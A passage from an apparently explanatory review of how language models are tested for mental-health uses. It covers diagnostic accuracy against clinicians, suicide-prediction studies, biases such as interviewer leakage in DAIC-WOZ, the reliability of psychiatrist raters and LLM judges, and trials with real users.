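None of the differences on individual interviews was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Most of the clinicians were still in training, with a median of three years in psychiatry. The researchers picked GPT-5.1 from the ten models because of its scores on these same three interviews, which makes its lead look a little larger than it would on new ones. The ten models averaged 61% under the same conditions.

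GPT-5.1's answers were majority votes over three runs, so it seems fair to pool the clinicians' answers too. The clinicians' most common answer was correct on 77% of the 300 items (69 errors), and the model's answer was correct on 72% (84 errors). Comparing the model with individual clinicians is closer to practice, since a clinic can't ask 40 colleagues about every patient, but the group result suggests that the model has not gone beyond what clinicians collectively know.

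Clinicians tended to err by making a judgment when the experts thought the interview gave too little information, whereas GPT-5.1 too often marked absent symptoms as impossible to assess, partly because it read the interviews instead of watching them. Nine of the symptoms, such as blunted affect (a marked lack of emotional expression), have to be seen, and the model got none of the nine right in the schizophrenia interview. Since the errors only partly overlapped, Lenz and colleagues simulated using the model to settle disagreements between pairs of clinicians. This worked better than choosing randomly between the two in all three interviews, and better than using board-certified colleagues in two. The study used three interviews performed by an actor, so it cannot show whether these results would hold for the range of patients on a real ward.

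### Predicting suicide and self-harm

Predicting who will come to harm differs from recognising a present illness, and the reference standard is what happens later. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies containing 35 million records. Most of the algorithms used structured health records and only a few used free text, so the results indicate how hard the task is more than how well language models perform it.

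In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms identified 45% of those who died by suicide and 46% of those later treated in hospital for self-harm. Specificity was about 95% for both. Because these events are rare, the PPV was only 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. The reviewers conclude that the algorithms are no better than older risk scales and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

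That conclusion depends partly on the treatment. A PPV of 6% means acting on about 17 flags to reach one person who would otherwise die, which is harder to justify for a hospital admission than for a phone call. Spittal and colleagues discuss a simulation in which contacting and following up flagged patients could be cost-effective in some circumstances. However, this wouldn't help the 55% whom the algorithm misses, and it could harm them if a low score led a service to offer them less. The reviewers recommend a full assessment of needs for everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm.

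A model with a good AUC can still miss most cases and be wrong in most of its flags. *Machine learning–based prediction of suicide attempts among adolescents* reports an AUC of 0.87 for a model that did not use text. At the threshold with the highest F1, the model found 30% of the adolescents who had attempted suicide, and 27% of its flags were correct.

### Design faults that inflate accuracy

Spittal and colleagues also used QUADAS-2, a standard tool for judging the risk of bias in diagnostic research, and rated three of the 53 studies as low risk, 26 as high and 24 as unclear. Several sources of bias affect tests of language models, and most make a model look better than it is.

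Many studies compare clearly ill people with healthy volunteers and leave out everyone in between. Suppose a model catches 90% of severe cases of depression and 50% of mild ones. A study that recruits its cases from a psychiatric ward will report a sensitivity of 90%, but in a general practice where three-quarters of cases are mild, the sensitivity will be 60%. Such studies also overstate specificity, because a clinic's non-cases include people with grief, anxiety or chronic pain. In the suicide review, studies that selected cases and controls had a pooled AUC of 0.93 for self-harm and a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 0.80 and 46% in studies that followed whole groups. The two sets of studies differed in other ways too, so selection may not explain the whole gap. Ernala's patient model likewise separated people with schizophrenia from volunteers whom clinicians had screened for psychiatric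 disorders, which is easier than separating schizophrenia from bipolar disorder.

The answer can also leak into the text the model reads. In DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of 189 recorded interviews, participants talk to Ellie, an animated interviewer whom a human operator controls. The depression labels come from the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in their paper *DAIC-WOZ*, trained one model on only the participants' words and another on only Ellie's. The participant model had an F1 of 0.85 and the Ellie model 0.88. Combining the two gave 0.90, which was then the best published result from text alone.

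Ellie's lines come from a fixed list of 191, so their predictive value came from which ones the operator chose. When participants said they had once been diagnosed with depression, Ellie would ask follow-up questions, such as whether they still went to therapy, and the model learned to use those questions as a sign of depression. They are informative, but they mostly identify people who have already told someone about a diagnosis, while a screening tool is supposed to find people with depression who haven't.

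Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, found the same problem in Italian interviews with 116 people. A model that read only the interviewer's words reached an F1 of 0.98, against 0.79 for one that read only the participant's. When they also checked DAIC-WOZ's separate test set, the Ellie model fell from 0.88 to 0.62 and the participant model from 0.85 to 0.59. The higher figures came from 35 interviews that the team had also used to choose the best settings, a common practice that favors settings that happen to suit those interviews. Researchers still use DAIC-WOZ, some more cautiously than before. For example, *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026) drops ten faulty sessions and does not offer its results as evidence of readiness for clinics.

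A test can also make a model look more accurate than it is if the people who set the reference standard have seen the model's answers. Suppose a model and a psychiatrist, working separately, agree about 70 of 100 patients. If the psychiatrist sees the model's answers first and adopts them in half of the 30 disagreements, agreement rises to 85 although the model is no better. This could easily happen with a tool like the one Fodor and colleagues built, which flags clinicians' ratings that look problematic. If the clinicians revised those ratings in response, nobody could use the revised ratings to measure the tool's accuracy.

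### Differences between groups

A model may work for most people in a sample but fail for others. In the SCID study, all five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women. GPT-4.1 Mini was 91% accurate for men and 82% for women, and the Llama model was 89% accurate for men and 72% for women. These gaps may reflect bias against women, but they could also arise if more of the women were depressed. GPT-4.1 Mini would show exactly the same gap if it had the sensitivity and specificity implied by the 2025 figures for both sexes, and 8% of the men and 21% of the women were depressed. A fair comparison needs sensitivity and specificity for each group.

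Differences by race depended on the model. For anxiety, GPT-4.1 Mini correctly classified 71% of both white and non-white participants, whereas GPT-5 Mini correctly classified 69% of white participants and 56% of non-white participants. Zhu and colleagues had so few non-white participants that they had to put them all into one category. They also had only 40 participants aged 65 or over. If the rate of depression in this group matched the rest of the sample, perhaps six would be depressed, which is too few to estimate sensitivity reliably.

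Many populations are missing from this research. Of the 75 social-media studies that Chancellor and De Choudhury reviewed, 54 used English. Nearly half of the 66 studies in the review by Leung and colleagues came from North America, and its regional count includes none from Africa or South America. Idioms of distress vary between languages and cultures, so a model's accuracy in English does not reliably predict its accuracy in Yoruba or Quechua.

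### What a sound accuracy study needs

A sound study recruits the people the model is meant for. If the intended use is screening in general practice, researchers should invite every eligible patient who comes in over a set period, including those with mild symptoms, other disorders or symptoms that are hard to interpret. The model should get the text it would get in use, including any automatic transcription errors. The researchers need to finalize the model's version, prompt and threshold before they see any results.

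Everyone should then have a structured diagnostic interview, because interviewing only the people the model flagged would not reveal the cases it missed. The interviewer should not know the model's answer. The interview has to take place within days of when the text was written, because the criteria for a depressive episode refer to a particular two-week period. Testing a model meant to predict suicide or self-harm instead requires following patients for the whole period the prediction covers.

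Such studies have to be large. If the true sensitivity is 80%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 people with the condition, which means recruiting around 2,500 patients where 10% have it. Estimating it separately for men and women with the same precision would take roughly twice as many. The report should give the four counts for the whole sample and for each important group, along with the number of texts that the model refused or failed to process. Reporting guidelines for accuracy studies also cover these details.

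The same patients should fill in the PHQ-9 or whatever questionnaire the clinic already uses. A depression-screening model that is no more accurate than the questionnaire would need some other advantage, such as reaching people who never fill in forms.

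## Professionals as raters of model answers

Supportive replies have no reference standard like the diagnosis used to check a detection model, so teams often ask professionals to read and score what a model wrote. Cho's *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* reviewed 20 studies of counselling chatbots published between 2020 and May 2025. Thirteen used qualitative assessment, such as scoring against a rubric, and 18 used automatic language measures, some of which count the words a reply shares with a reference reply. None of the 20 studies reported independent clinical validation in real care.

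### From simulated patient to LLM judge

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 messages from imaginary users for a model to answer. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. In the vaguest version of a message about alcohol, the writer mentions an "elaborate" after-work routine and bad mornings. In the most direct version, the writer reports drinking far more than before and says their wife keeps asking about alcoholism.

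A single message can't show whether a model notices danger that emerges slowly. Other teams therefore use whole conversations with a *simulated patient*, which is a person or a second model playing a patient from a written profile. *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), built at the digital health company Sword Health, is a typical example. A program draws the patient's characteristics from a large pool, a language model turns them into a four-paragraph life story, and the patient model receives the characteristics, the story and instructions on how to write. Without the writing instructions, the simulated patients' messages were almost ten times as long as those of psychologists playing the same patients.

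The team also needs a rubric, which lists the qualities to score and describes what each score means. The raters usually practise on a few examples before scoring the rest alone. Good studies hide which model wrote each answer. Afterwards the team measures how much the raters agreed and combines their scores by averaging, voting or discussion.

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, estimate that reviewing 1,000 conversations with ten replies each took 80 to 170 hours. To save professionals' time, many teams add an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores conversations using the rubric. They adjust the judge's instructions until its scores match the professionals' on a sample, then have it score everything else. The judge can therefore repeat any fault in the professionals' scores across thousands of conversations that no professional has read.

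### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues tested whether professionals agree closely enough for this to work. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) answered the 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales and practising together. They then scored all 360 answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written each answer.

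The main measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. By convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and 0.75 or above is excellent. For a single psychiatrist's scores, the ICC ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer conveyed the model's limits and the need for professional help) to 0.295 for active listening.

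Averaging the raters' scores improves reliability, but only slowly as raters are added. The three psychiatrists' average scores had an ICC between 0.22 and 0.56, depending on the quality being rated. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, reaching 0.75 would take eight psychiatrists for active listening and 32 for boundaries.

In interviews afterwards, the three psychiatrists described different ideas of good care. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone, and gave the highest scores, averaging 4.19. Another, whose scores averaged 3.76, worried that a safe but cold answer would make the person close the chat and not try again. The third, whose scores averaged 3.64, stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a model usually can't know.

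The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries. The third psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, reserving high scores for answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The first psychiatrist was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. The third gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that the first scored 4, so averaging their scores gives those 163 answers a 3, a score neither psychiatrist chose.

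The rubric probably made this worse. Its boundaries scale combined two questions, whether the answer stated the model's role and whether it recommended professional care, so an answer that only recommended care had no obvious place on the scale. When Flathers and colleagues asked separately, as a yes-or-no question, whether an answer contained a not-a-doctor disclaimer, pairs of coders agreed on 93% of answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .79. Raters can agree that a disclaimer is missing even if they disagree about whether the answer should include one.

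Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that more training would not remove it. This is convincing for boundaries, where the strictest rater could state the rule behind the scores. It is less certain for the other qualities, because with only one psychiatrist per philosophy, the study can't separate a clinical outlook from a personal habit of marking high or low. No psychiatrist scored the same answer twice, so their consistency is also unknown. The harm scores are particularly hard to interpret, because the rubric gives a 5 to a harmless answer while the analysis treats high scores as signs of more harm.

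Raters disagreed more on some of the most dangerous topics. The mean absolute deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread, was 0.60 points for answers about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Raters disagreed as much about hallucinations as about suicidal thoughts. The difference between suicidal thoughts and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale. It is more worrying that reliability was poor on all eight qualities.

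### Six clinicians and a checklist

Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) got a much more encouraging result in *K-Bench*. A language model played patients facing suicide risk, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, sometimes several at once, as well as patients at no risk. Six clinicians, some still in training, rated 151 of these conversations, with at least three raters for each. They mostly answered "yes", "partly" or "no" to specific items, such as whether the model being tested had explored triggers, protective factors and immediate safety. Each clinician had first rated five practice conversations and received individual feedback on where their answers differed from the expected ones.

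When two clinicians answered the same item, they gave the same answer 89.4% of the time. A judge built on GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items.

| What they assessed | Two clinicians agree | Judge agrees with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of suicide risk (none, low, high or imminent) | 65.7% | 77.5% |
| Severity of self-harm risk (same levels) | 83.9% | 86.8% |
| Risk exploration | 82.1% | 87.0% |
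| Clinical judgement | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| Ethics, support, knowledge, culture and boundaries | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| All scored items (without the severity ratings) | 89.4% | 94.2% |

### How both results can be true

Much of the difference in agreement comes from what the raters had to decide. Clinicians with quite different philosophies can all see whether the model asked about the person's immediate safety, but scoring an answer's empathy from 1 to 5 means weighing many things at once. K-Bench's clinicians agreed least on the severity of suicide risk, the item most like such an overall judgement. Most of their disagreements about severity were between neighbouring levels, especially "high" and "imminent", a distinction a triage service badly needs.

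Training also affects ratings, because individual feedback pulls raters towards the designers' reading of a rubric. Jafari and colleagues warn that after long calibration, ratings can measure conformity instead of independent judgement. A checklist requires some conformity, since all raters should mean the same thing by "explored protective factors". But agreement doesn't establish construct validity. Six clinicians could agree that a model had asked about every risk factor and still disagree about whether a frightened teenager should face so many questions.

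The studies also measured agreement differently. K-Bench reports raw agreement, with no correction for chance. Suppose two raters each pass 95% of answers at random, without reading them. They will both pass an answer 90.25% of the time and both fail it 0.25% of the time, so they will agree on 90.5% of answers. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this, and so does the simpler Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

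As with alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. K-Bench's 89.4% could correspond to very different values, which are shown here as if every item had only two possible answers.

| Share of answers that are "yes" | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if raters agree on 89.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.79 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.41 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.12 |

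Vowels and colleagues don't report how often the clinicians gave each answer, so readers can't tell which row is closest. The models they later tested averaged above 98 out of 100 on every dimension except risk exploration, where they averaged about 80. This suggests one of the lower rows for the other dimensions, although the clinicians' sample may have been more mixed. For risk exploration, if 80% of the clinicians' answers were "yes", their 82.1% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.44, which is moderate at best.

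In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that psychiatrists and psychologists had reviewed more than 1,800 answers to users in serious mental-health situations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each had called 30% of answers undesirable, they would have agreed 58% of the time by chance, and kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be between 0.31 and 0.45.

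Chance-corrected measures can also understate agreement. If nearly all the answers are about equally good, real differences between them explain little of the variation in scores, and the ICC will be low even when raters are only half a point apart. This may explain part of the poor result in the psychiatrists' study, but not all of it, because raw agreement was also low. The most lenient and the strictest psychiatrist gave identical scores in only 33% of comparisons.

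### What the checklist found in 125 configurations

Vowels and colleagues used the judge to score 125 configurations of 33 models on the same 200 simulated patients. Each configuration combined a model version with a set of background instructions and a reasoning setting. Scores for supportive conversation averaged 99.8 out of 100 and never fell below 87. Scores for risk exploration, which means asking questions to find out how much danger someone is in, averaged 80 and ranged from 22 to 93. A model can therefore be supportive throughout a conversation without finding out whether the person has a suicide plan.

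The bottom of that range exaggerates the differences between most models. On a combined-risk score, which covers clinical judgement and risk exploration, the two configurations of a small IBM model, Granite 4.0 H Micro, scored 52 and 70. The other 123 configurations all scored above 81. Since clinical judgement scores were close to 100 for almost all configurations, the lowest risk exploration score among those 123 was probably about 60.

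Supportive prompts and extra reasoning did not reliably make models safer. Telling a model to be a warm source of emotional support raised the combined-risk score in 24 of 61 matched comparisons and lowered it in 37. Those instructions did not tell the model to screen for risk, which may explain why they helped so little. More reasoning before each reply raised the score in 9 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 21. The average change was less than one point in both cases, but scores for some configurations changed much more, so a clinic would need to test the exact configuration it plans to use.

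The simulated patients are a weak point. To check their realism, the team compared chunks of their text, about 20 words long, with chunks from 50 voice conversations between real people and a chatbot called Amanda. The studies that supplied those conversations had excluded users at risk, so the comparison gives no evidence that the simulated suicidal patients talk like suicidal people, who may hint, deny everything or leave the conversation. Chunks of 20 words are also too short to show whether a disclosure unfolds at a realistic pace.

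Kivira Health, a British company, paid for the platform's engineering, and its chief technology officer is one of the two lead authors. The project also had public research funding. The team keeps the test conversations, full rubric and judge instructions secret so that developers can't train their models on them. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from recalculating the agreement figures or judging whether the items reflect good care. No patients took part, so a high score means that a model followed the checklist but doesn't show that it helped anyone.

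Vowels and colleagues describe two similar tests with public materials, which make the tests easier to check but also easier to game. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, using 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns with models from three providers. SIM-VAIL tests nine chatbots with 30 adversarial patient profiles and ends each conversation after ten turns or when the chatbot meets set criteria for failure. Because it stops at failure, SIM-VAIL can't show whether a chatbot would have recovered from a mistake.

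### How far a judge can replace clinicians

K-Bench's judge matched the consensus more often (94.2%) than clinicians matched each other (89.4%). Vowels and colleagues take this to mean that the judge applied the rubric more consistently than individual clinicians did, and they report that VERA-MH found the same pattern. But a consensus reduces the effect of individual errors, so almost any competent rater will agree with it more often than with one colleague.

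A fairer comparison is between the judge and a single clinician, with both measured against the consensus. Suppose three clinicians answer a yes-or-no item and the majority decides. If pairs agree 89.4% of the time, all three must agree on 84.1% of items. On the other 15.9%, two of the three are in the majority. A typical clinician will therefore match the majority on 84.1% + (2/3 × 15.9%) = 94.7% of items, slightly above the judge's 94.2%. This calculation slightly overstates the clinicians' performance, because each one's own answer counts towards the majority. The judge also had an advantage, because its figure comes from the conversations used to calibrate it, and there is no separate figure for a held-back set. The judge seems to be about as good as one trained clinician, which is still useful because it can read thousands of conversations.

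Matching a professional can be easy on looser ratings, because professionals may agree only weakly with each other. Pombal and colleagues had four psychologists score simulated therapy sessions with three models, then compared their rankings of the sessions. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings, ranged from 0.12 to 0.39 for pairs of psychologists and from 0.16 to 0.42 between the automated judge and each psychologist. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.39 means that two raters put about 69% of pairs of sessions in the same order, and a tau of 0.12 means 56%, compared with 50% by chance.

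LLM judges also match experts more closely on some qualities than on others. For MentalAlign-70k, Badawi and colleagues had three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges score ten replies to each of 1,000 counselling messages on seven qualities, giving 70,000 scores per judge. The LLM judges ranked the models much as the experts did on guidance, with ICCs from 0.85 to 0.95, but the ICCs for safety were only 0.26 to 0.69. The judges also overrated empathy by 0.58 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

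The low figures for safety partly reflect how little the models differed, since the experts gave every model an average of at least 4.46 out of 5. The high figures for guidance compare average scores across many conversations, so they show that a judge can tell a better model from a worse one, but not that it can pick out one dangerous reply among a thousand safe ones. The judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and current models may do better.

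Using a newer model as the judge does not necessarily solve the problem with safety scores. *Optimizing Small Local Language Models for Culturally Competent Mental Health Counseling* (Han, So and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with those of ten Korean psychiatrists. The psychiatrists rated GPT-4o's replies to diary entries as safer than those of three smaller models trained on Korean counselling data. GPT-5's safety scores bunched near the top of the scale, leaving little room to show such differences.

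Changing the judge can change the results even when the answers stay the same. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, had to replace judge models that their developers had withdrawn. The newer models gave the same answers lower scores on nearly every quality, with the largest drops in qualities such as empathy and active listening. A chatbot's empathy score could therefore fall from one year to the next only because the new judge was stricter. Sprigler and colleagues also found that three benchmarks' scoring systems ranked models in much the same order, so rankings may be more stable than absolute scores. K-Bench avoids the problem by using a fixed version of GPT-4o as its judge, but only for as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

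### Testing without a single right answer

Flathers and colleagues avoided disputes over what counts as good advice by recording what each answer advised. An LLM judge extracted 494,328 mentions of treatments and other resources from 35,055 answers by 41 models, and labeled each mention as recommended or advised against. People can agree on this much more easily than on quality. Pairs of coders had an alpha of .84 on whether an answer advised against something, and the judge's agreement with them was .83. The team ran the judge against the 200-answer test set only once, so they could not tune it to that set.

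An audit like this can still find problems. The team also asked 29 of the models to rate treatments for the same cases from −3 to +3, then compared each model's recommendations with its own ratings. Between 3% and 14% of the recommendations were for options that the same model had rated below zero. Many of these were not real contradictions. For example, the models on average rated two antipsychotics slightly below zero as a first choice for obsessive-compulsive disorder, but 291 of the 293 answers that mentioned them included a condition, such as adding them when another treatment had only partly worked. Under an answer key of only first-choice treatments, that sensible advice would have been marked wrong.

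The audit also included two people who probably needed no treatment. In response to an open question, models listed an average of 1.6 interventions for someone under ordinary stress and 5.0 for someone whose spouse had died three weeks earlier, compared with 11.8 across all cases. These figures suggest some restraint, but the audit had no answer key, so it can't show whether five suggestions are too many for the bereaved person.

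The platform described in *Mindbench.ai* (Dwyer, Flathers and colleagues, 2025) stores the average expert score for each possible reply and the standard deviation, which measures how much the experts differed. The format comes from an established test of suicide-intervention skills. In one item, a client has thoughts too terrible to tell anyone. Experts gave an average score of −2.14 (standard deviation 1.07) to a reply in which the helper claims to be an objective professional. They agreed more closely on a reply that reflected the client's fear of shocking people, which averaged +2.14 (standard deviation 0.38).

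That extra number affects how to interpret a model's errors. A model that rated the bad reply −1 and the good reply +1 would miss the experts' average by 1.14 points both times. Its score for the bad reply would be about one standard deviation from the average, so some of the experts may well have given a similar score. Its score for the good reply would be three standard deviations away, which is much harder to defend as a difference of opinion.

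### What a rater study should report

Readers need to know the raters' profession, experience, country of training and any ties to the developer or research team. All three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues trained in the United States, and all eight coders in the audit of 41 models came from the author team. Dwyer and colleagues point out that most clinicians who scored cases for HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark for general health, did not specialise in mental health.

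Researchers should also report what the raters knew about the source of each reply. Jafari and colleagues hid the models' names, while Vowels and colleagues do not state whether they did. Hiding names may not be enough when a study compares models with human counsellors, because length and style can reveal who wrote a reply. Asking raters to guess who wrote each reply would show how well the blinding worked.

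A study should report reliability for every item, including raw agreement, a chance-corrected coefficient and the number of times raters gave each answer. If it averages several raters' scores, it should also report the reliability of a single rater. The ten Korean psychiatrists' averaged scores for cultural appropriateness had an ICC of 0.575 for the best of the small models and 0.211 for GPT-4o. By the standard formula, a single psychiatrist's scores would have ICCs of about 0.12 and 0.03, respectively. The difference between the two models also suggests that raters who agree about one model's answers may not agree about another's. Having each rater score some answers twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from individual raters scoring the same answer differently each time.

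Published results should show where raters disagreed. Jafari and colleagues released every rating, and they recommend asking raters to state their clinical approach before they begin, so that later users of the ratings can see which approach lay behind each score. For safety, a study could report the share of answers that at least one rater considered dangerous, because such warnings are hidden by an average or by a majority vote like the one at krisenchat. Answers on which the experts disagree are also good candidates for human review once a model is in use.

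People who have lived with mental illness should also take part, and studies should report what they did. K-Bench's ten-person panel included people with experience as patients, who helped decide what the test would measure, but only clinicians rated the conversations. Dwyer and colleagues worked with the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American patient and family organisation, and consulted a patient advisory board about their platform. People who have sought help in a crisis may know better than a psychiatrist whether a safe but cold reply would have made them close the chat. Jafari and colleagues expect that adding patients and carers would increase disagreement among raters. If so, studies should publish each group's scores separately, because a pooled average would hide cases where clinicians approve of a reply that would make patients leave the chat.

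## Experiments with people using the model

Raters score existing answers, but a user has to choose what to tell the model to get an answer and then decide whether to act on it. Accuracy can fall at either step, and measuring the drop requires observing people as they use the model.

### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

The most detailed evidence comes from general medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right action for each. Four other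 doctors listed the conditions worth considering, and the conditions a participant named counted as correct if they included any on the doctors' combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the NHS's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The team also gave the full scenarios to the models with no user involved.

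| Model | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition came up in chats with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The paper's abstract describes both results as no better than the control group's, but the model users were significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which works out to about 47% of cases if the model users averaged about a third. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right action, and all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

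Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people with a scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign that a doctor would have asked about.

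Accuracy fell further after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions. The scoring may also explain part of the gap between models and users, since any match counted and a model answering alone may have listed more conditions than people did.

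User satisfaction would have been a poor measure of these problems. Participants who used GPT-4o did worse than the controls at naming conditions, but were more likely to say they would recommend language models for medical questions.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted the results either. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models mostly beat the 60% pass mark, but in some scenarios a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The team also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. These named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and struggled with different scenarios than people did. They also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 model-scenario pairings, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Tests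 like K-Bench and MindEval, which rely on simulated patients, may have the same problems.

The experiment is limited because its participants were not ill and worked from a written description that contained every relevant symptom. Someone with suicidal thoughts might deliberately leave out the most important fact, out of shame or fear of what would happen next. All three models also date from 2024, and newer ones could do better with users. But the models already name a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge would improve results little on this task. Improvement would have to come mainly from asking users for missing facts and giving advice that is hard to misread.

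### From 95% to 34% in three steps

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used this trial to estimate how much accuracy falls each time the test becomes more like real use.

| Test conditions | Relevant condition named | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one prompt | 95% | |
| Patients' own wording, one message | 83% | 12 |
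| Patients' own wording, several turns | 64% | 19 |
| Real users give the final answer | 34% | 30 |

The first two drops come from what Raman and colleagues call *task assumptions*, about whether the conversations in a test resemble those in real use. Researchers can check these by collecting real conversations, and can build a better benchmark with patients' own messages and several turns. The last drop comes from *outcome assumptions*, such as the assumption that people will accept a correct suggestion. A benchmark scores only what the model wrote, so even one that reproduced the conversations perfectly would have given a score of 64%. That is 30 points too high, about half of the total gap of 61 points. Closing the rest of the gap requires observing what people decide, which Raman and colleagues propose doing in stages, after the cheaper checks.

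The drop at each step depends on the order of the steps. If Raman and colleagues had added several turns before switching to patients' wording, the drops of 12 and 19 points might have been different. They state that the two task steps would total 31 points in either order, but this holds only if both come before the users' decision. In their figures, people ended up with a relevant condition about 53% as often as the model mentioned one (34/64). If the same ratio applied to the models' answers to a doctor's full description, people would have scored about 50%. The decision, placed first, would then account for 45 points and the two task steps for only 16.

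The split also depends on how many conversations are counted as mentioning a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues' own analysis found one in about 69% of conversations, which would make the split 26 and 35 points. "About half" is therefore a rough figure from one trial, and Raman and colleagues offer the breakdown as a way to choose which assumptions to test first. But on any of these calculations, at least 30 points are lost after the model has written its answer.

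The simulated patients scored 61%, close to the 64% that Raman and colleagues found for conversations with real users. Perhaps the simulation lost about as much accuracy during the conversation as real conversations do, then hardly any when the simulated patients made their decisions, because a language model playing a patient tends to accept good advice. The match could also be a coincidence, since the simulated patients' results tracked real people's poorly from one scenario to the next.

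### One therapy session, rated blind

Therapy rarely has a right answer, unlike the advice in Bean and colleagues' scenarios, so *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) combined live users with the expert ratings described in the previous section. The study randomly assigned 227 people to a session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They had the session with a plain language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same kind of model with an added reasoning system called the Limbic Layer, or a licensed therapist. According to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*, the participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the study used six therapists and held all sessions by text.

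Twenty-two clinicians then read the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session, and scored them on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which covers skills such as setting an agenda and helping patients reach their own conclusions. Models with the Limbic Layer scored higher than both the plain models and the therapists. Their average score was 43% higher than the plain models' average, and the clinicians preferred them to the plain models about 83% of the time. Limbic also reports that 74.3% of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10% of the therapists' sessions, which presumably means they scored above the 90th percentile of those sessions.

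What a 43% lead means depends on the underlying scores. The full scale runs from 0 to 66, and 40 is a common pass mark for competence. A 43% lead could be a score of about 29 against 20, which is well below that mark, or 50 against 35, which is comfortably above it.

The comparison included only six human therapists. If the three groups were about the same size, each therapist conducted about a dozen sessions, and one or two weak therapists could have noticeably lowered the average. Therapists also lose more than a model does when they work by text, because they can't use their voice or see the patient's face. The result is best read as a comparison with these six therapists working by text.

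Limbic sells the system, and its researchers led the study, according to the company's press release, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026). Random assignment and blind rating leave less room for bias than in most company research. But they do not show whether the plain models were given the best possible instructions, which matters a lot for the 43% figure.

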